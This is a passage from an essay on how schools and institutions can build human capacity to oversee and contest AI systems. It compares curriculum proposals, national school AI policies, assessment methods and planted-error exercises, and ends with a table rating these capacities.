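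### When only some people can contest

A society can have plenty of oversight capacity in total and still leave many people without any. Suppose an agency's AI tool wrongly rejects 1,000 claims. Two hundred of the claimants are well educated or know a lawyer, and 60% of them notice the mistake and appeal. Only 10% of the other 800 do. The agency receives 120 appeals from the first group and 80 from the second, so most of the appeals come from a fifth of the people it has wronged. If the agency uses appeals to find faults in the tool, it will be quicker to fix the faults that affect the first group.

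Better schooling that doubled the second group's rate would add 80 appeals. Free advice that reached half of the group and raised that half's rate to 60% would add 200. A specialist who found the fault could get all 1,000 cases reopened if the agency had to act on the finding. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why education shouldn't be the only remedy. Adults who left school long ago also need help now.

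Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For*, proposes that institutions ask who becomes more capable through an AI system and who only receives its output. A learning platform could give all pupils access to AI but teach only the confident ones to question it, by giving them open-ended coaching while steering struggling pupils towards finishing exercises.

### Where the next experts will come from

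Schools can teach the basics, but most expertise comes from doing a job. Suppose an agency needs 20 experienced referees, each of whom stays for 20 years after five years of training. It loses one a year, so it needs about five trainees at any time. If an AI tool takes over the trainees' cases, the agency can save five salaries, and its rulings may look no worse for years. After ten years, half of the experienced referees will have left, and training their replacements will take another five years.

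Christodoulou thinks AI might reduce demand for entry-level workers in particular. But employers may want more beginners if AI makes them useful sooner. Alenezi cites a large study of customer support in which AI raised productivity by 14% on average, with most of the benefit going to less experienced workers. However, beginners who can do the work only with AI may not be developing expertise.

An employer has little reason to pay for training alone, because a competitor can hire the people it has trained. Governments could fund training posts, as many already do for doctors, and professional bodies could require a certain number of unaided cases before licensing anyone. Yao recommends giving newcomers hard cases and giving experienced staff time to examine borderline ones. Even people who understand the danger of losing skills may disagree about what to do. In van Heesch and colleagues'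 discussion, some software designers kept certain tasks from AI because they feared this loss, while others saw no point in doing what a machine could do for them.

### What reformers and their critics would teach

Hess, in *AI Changes NOTHING About What Students Need to Learn*, wants schools to keep teaching literature, history, mathematics, science, languages and the arts, because people can't spot inaccuracies in a subject they know nothing about. Hess also points to the poor record of people who predict which skills will be useful. In 1989 Arnold Packer, a former US assistant secretary of labor, thought it silly for pupils to dissect frogs and praised a programme in which they learned about photocopiers and fax machines. In 2000 a federal commission named computer programming one of the three hottest jobs in information technology, but the number of programming positions fell by 60% between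 2001 and 2019.

These examples are a good reason not to build a curriculum around today's chatbots, but they don't show that the existing curriculum teaches the right things. Hess wants pupils to learn Civil War battles, Euclidean geometry and the periodic table. But a school that wants to teach more statistics has to take the time from something, and it can't decide whether that should be geometry by appealing to the general value of knowledge.

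Christodoulou is more concerned with the order and method of teaching. She welcomes AI at work, where the aim is to finish the job, but wants pupils to master the component skills first. Pupils who paste an essay question into a chatbot may say that professionals do the same, but she replies that if professionals did nothing more, their jobs wouldn't last. Her argument doesn't settle which component skills people need. Pupils in the Calculator-Aware Number project became good at arithmetic even though their teachers had dropped the standard written methods.

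The OECD's policy paper reports what seven science education experts concluded when asked to imagine that AI surpassed human experts at all scientific reasoning. They wanted schools to produce "competent outsiders", people who aren't specialists but can understand and evaluate scientific information. Pupils would spend more time on probability, on how a change in one thing affects another, and on asking how anyone knows a claim is true. They wouldn't all have to cover every science in detail. According to the paper, the experts had favoured such goals before AI, so their conclusions may reflect their existing views more than what AI changes.

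A policymaker at the workshop asked, more radically, whether schools need to teach reading in the usual way when AI can summarise and explain any text. Schools clearly do if people are to oversee AI, because a claimant who could read her ruling only through an AI summary would depend on one system to find the mistakes of another.

Others would cut academic content much further. Hess quotes, and disagrees with, the psychologist Howard Gardner's prediction that by 2050 children will need only a few years of reading, writing and arithmetic and a little coding, because AI will do most other mental work so well that doing it will be optional for people. *AI, Messy Jobs, and the Future of Schooling* (Petrilli, 2026), a review of a book by three economists, gives a more sympathetic account of the case for human skills. The economists expect AI to take over single, well-defined tasks such as filing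 a tax return. People would keep "messy" jobs, such as running a factory, which combine many tasks that are hard to separate and often involve conflict.

Overseers do need to deal with people. For example, a referee who finds a pattern of errors has to persuade a manager to act on it. But schools have had little success teaching judgement as a skill separate from any subject, so dropping subject knowledge to make room for judgement could leave pupils with less of both. Petrilli also thinks group work is only part of what schools should offer.

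Yao argues that institutions should deliberately maintain certain human abilities even if AI carries out every task perfectly. People would still have to choose AI's goals, give reasons for relying on it, challenge it, refuse it when necessary and take part in the practices it changes. For example, an agency could apply an unfair rule correctly, and someone would have to object to the rule. Yao fears that people will lose these abilities if AI leaves them few occasions to practise.

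This argument doesn't get weaker as AI improves, unlike one that relies on AI making mistakes. But Yao offers no data on how quickly these abilities fade or how much practice would preserve them, so a school can't use the argument to decide how many hours to spend on each. Apart from Gardner, all these writers want pupils to know a lot about the world. Much of their disagreement is about which exercises are worth the time, and that should be tested with experiments.

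### When to let pupils use AI

A school that teaches 25 hours a week for 38 weeks has 950 lesson hours a year, which all curricular proposals must share. Keeping AI away from younger pupils until they have learned the basics takes up none of those hours by itself. *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* (Stan, 2026) reports that Norway decided to bar children aged 6 to 13 from using generative AI at school from late August 2026. Those aged 14 to 16 may use it only under a teacher's supervision. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that young children who used AI risked skipping important steps in their education, according to Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026).

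China restricts pupils' use of AI but also teaches them about it. In 2025 its education ministry told schools not to let primary pupils use open-ended AI generators on their own. The same year, the city of Beijing began requiring primary and secondary schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year.

Sweden is cutting back on screens more generally. *Sweden set to ban mobile phones in schools* (Brooks, 2026) describes plans for a ban from the autumn and a grant of 555 million kronor ($59 million) for textbooks. The government also proposed changing the school law to put more emphasis on knowledge (Regeringskansliet, *Nya läroplaner*, 2026). The phone ban removes one way of reaching a chatbot in class, but its main purpose is to reduce distraction.

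Estonia appears to have chosen the opposite course. Its AI Leap programme brings AI into schools and is developing a learning application for pupils. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) gives part of the reason. In early 2024, 90% of upper-secondary pupils in one study had already used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of the teachers said they had never used it in their work. By spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed in AI Leap's training programme had used it, although teachers who join such a programme are probably keener on AI than most.

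The Estonian and Norwegian policies conflict less than they seem, because AI Leap began with upper-secondary pupils, who are mostly 16 or older. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that the programme is now expanding to vocational schools. Its head, Ivo Visak, says that younger pupils are already using AI on a massive scale. If Estonia extends the programme to them too, the two countries will have clearly different policies for the same ages.

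There is some evidence for teaching a skill before pupils use a tool for it. The results on calculators were generally reassuring except for nine- and ten-year-olds, and beginners are worse than experts at rejecting wrong AI advice. But no experiment has tested an age limit for AI. A school ban also doesn't cover homework, where the pupils in the Chinese county seem to have lost most of their practice. Moving one hour of homework a week into supervised lessons would take 38 hours a year, or 4% of the timetable.

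Age is only a rough guide to skill, since some 12-year-olds write better than some 15-year-olds. Instead of setting an age limit, a school could let pupils use AI for a task once they had shown that they could do a simple version without it. This would suit individual pupils better, but teachers would have to keep testing them. To find out whether an age limit improves how well pupils work without AI, a country could introduce one in half of its districts a year before the others.

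### Unaided and oral exams

A good essay used to be fairly strong evidence that the pupil understood the subject. Now a school that marks only the finished text may give a high grade to someone who can't explain it. Petrilli cites a survey in which a quarter of American high-school students admitted to cheating with AI. But policing AI use can harm pupils who have good reasons for using it, such as those with disabilities or writing in a second language.

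Yao instead proposes deciding what each task should show about a pupil and then asking for evidence of that. Pupils might defend an essay aloud, explain why they rejected an AI suggestion, or apply an idea to a new case in class. Some tasks would remain free of AI because memory or fluency is the point.

The experiments that took AI away give schools a strong reason to test students regularly without it, since homework marks can rise while learning falls. Most school systems already hold such exams, so this may need few extra resources. England's Curriculum and Assessment Review, which reported in November 2025, kept written exams as the main form of assessment, partly because AI makes coursework less trustworthy. It also recommended cutting the time 16-year-olds spend in exams by at least 10%.

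Oral exams are better for finding out whether pupils can answer an objection, but they take a lot of teachers' time and are unreliable when short. A teacher with 150 pupils would need nearly 38 hours to question each for 15 minutes. Suppose an oral exam has five questions and pupils need four right answers to pass. A pupil who could answer 70% of all the questions that might be asked would fail 47% of the time, while one who could answer only half would pass 19% of the time. Nervous pupils might also show less than they know.

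A five-minute conversation about written work would be more practical. It would take 12.5 hours for 150 pupils and would often reveal that a pupil couldn't explain their own argument. Teachers could then look more closely at that pupil's work without basing a grade on a few questions.

### Tutors that give hints

An AI tutor that gives hints could help pupils without taking away their practice. Teacher magazine distinguishes general chatbots, which are built to complete tasks efficiently, from educational tools, which can be designed to support learning. The magazine was discussing the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook*, a 2026 report that warns of skills wasting away.

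In the Turkish experiment, hints did no more than prevent harm, and the Harvard tutor's benefits may not have lasted. Schools therefore have a better case for replacing plain chatbots with these tutors than for replacing teachers. The tutors need little extra lesson time, but a pupil at home who wants the answer can open another chatbot.

AI Leap's foundation commissioned ethicists at the University of Tartu to assess its programme. They identified 12 risks, including more work for teachers, less reliable assessment, and price increases that could strain the state budget. Their main conclusion was that AI could greatly strengthen Estonian education, but only if educational goals determined how schools used it.

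### Exercises with planted errors

Pupils could also practise supervision by checking AI work that contains known errors. A history class might receive five short AI answers about the causes of the First World War, one of which puts events in the wrong order. A mathematics class might look for the line where a solution goes wrong. Ten minutes a week would add up to just over six hours a year in each subject and could replace some ordinary quizzes.

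Teachers scoring these exercises need to record both the share of errors a pupil catches and the share of sound answers the pupil rejects, because a single count can mislead. Suppose a teacher gives out 20 AI answers, four of them wrong. Mia flags all 20, catching all four errors but also rejecting 16 sound answers. Leo flags five and catches three errors. If the teacher counts only errors caught, Mia scores four and Leo three. If the teacher counts correct verdicts, Leo scores 17 and Mia four, but a pupil who flagged nothing would score 16.

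The sound answers should include some that look wrong, such as a surprising but accurate statistic. Some of the errors should be omissions, which pupils won't find by rereading the text. Teachers could also ask pupils how sure they are of each verdict and show them the results, so that pupils practise calibration with almost no extra work. Real mistakes collected from AI systems would be better than invented ones, because teachers may not guess how a system fails. A shared national collection would save teachers time, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

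These exercises can't reproduce the boredom of real supervision, so employers would have to deal with it. If only one output in 200 were wrong, a pupil might read for weeks without finding an error. But if a fifth are wrong, pupils may learn to suspect too much.

The exercises also depend on subject knowledge, so they should supplement ordinary lessons. The French workshop on questioning chatbots is somewhat encouraging, but nobody knows whether its benefits lasted. A year-long trial could show whether pupils who did these exercises became better at checking unfamiliar AI output than pupils who spent the same time doing the work themselves.

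### Statistics for everyone or a course on AI

There is a strong case for giving statistics more time, because people have applied ideas such as control groups and sample size to subjects they never studied. The OECD's experts also wanted pupils to do more of this kind of reasoning. A one-hour lesson each week would take 38 hours a year. But much of the best evidence comes from university students, so schools can't assume that 14-year-olds would gain as much.

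Time for statistics might come from geometry or algebra, which would worry people who want to train future specialists, because auditing an AI system takes more mathematics than contesting a ruling. Schools could teach everyone the core ideas by 16 and keep enough algebra for pupils who want to go further. They could also teach some statistics in other subjects. In a history lesson on whether a law reduced crime, for example, pupils could ask what happened in places without such a law. In response to its curriculum review, England's government said it would explore a qualification in data science and AI for 16- to 18-year-olds. That could help produce specialists, but it wouldn't reach pupils who didn't choose it.

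Separate courses on AI take little class time. Beijing's eight hours are less than 1% of a 950-hour school year. A course also makes someone responsible for the subject, which can easily go untaught when every teacher is expected to cover it. The OECD's AI literacy framework could help shape such courses, according to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*.

But the evidence for these courses is thin. One short lesson made pupils distrust right answers as well as wrong ones, and facts about particular systems soon go out of date. Alenezi describes a study of beginners whose instructions to an AI programming tool had failed. Success depended on whether they had told the tool enough about the inputs, the results they wanted and the unusual cases, and replacing their informal words with technical terms hardly helped. A pupil has to understand the problem to supply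 the missing details, and a course on AI can't teach the problems of every subject.

A few hours on how AI systems learn, who builds them and how to measure their accuracy would probably be worthwhile. A longer course would need evidence that it does more for pupils than spending the same time checking AI work in history, science or mathematics.

### How the capacities compare

The ratings in this table are judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them. The last column assumes that schools can't lengthen the day.

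| Capacity | Does oversight need it? | Can school teach it? | Does AI use erode it? | What does it displace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close reading and background knowledge | Yes, for everyone | Yes, over many years | Probably, when pupils outsource homework | Little, because schools already teach it |
| Number sense and estimation | Yes, to catch implausible figures | Yes | Little sign of it with calculators; unknown with AI | Some written arithmetic |
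| Statistical reasoning | Yes, for claims about causes and for finding faults across many cases | Probably; good evidence of transfer, mostly in adults | Unknown | Up to 38 hours in one year, perhaps from geometry |
| Working out an argument | Yes, especially for contesting | Probably, through writing and discussion | Possibly, when AI writes the argument | Some coverage of other topics |
| Checking sources | Yes, for public claims; less for individual rulings | Yes; five hours of lessons helped | Unclear, though people rarely open the sources AI cites | Very little |
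| Calibration | Yes, to decide what to recheck | Unclear; regular feedback might help | Mixed evidence | Very little, if quizzes include it |
| Knowing how AI works and fails | Partly; it rarely shows which answer is wrong | Yes, but some of it dates quickly | No clear evidence; use may also create false confidence | Two to eight hours a year |
| Knowing how to appeal and get help | Yes, for contesting | Probably, though evidence is lacking | No clear evidence | A few hours of civics |
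| Unaided professional skill | Yes, for supervising work that is hard to test | Only the foundations | Probably in trainees; uncertain in experts | Mostly employers' time and money |
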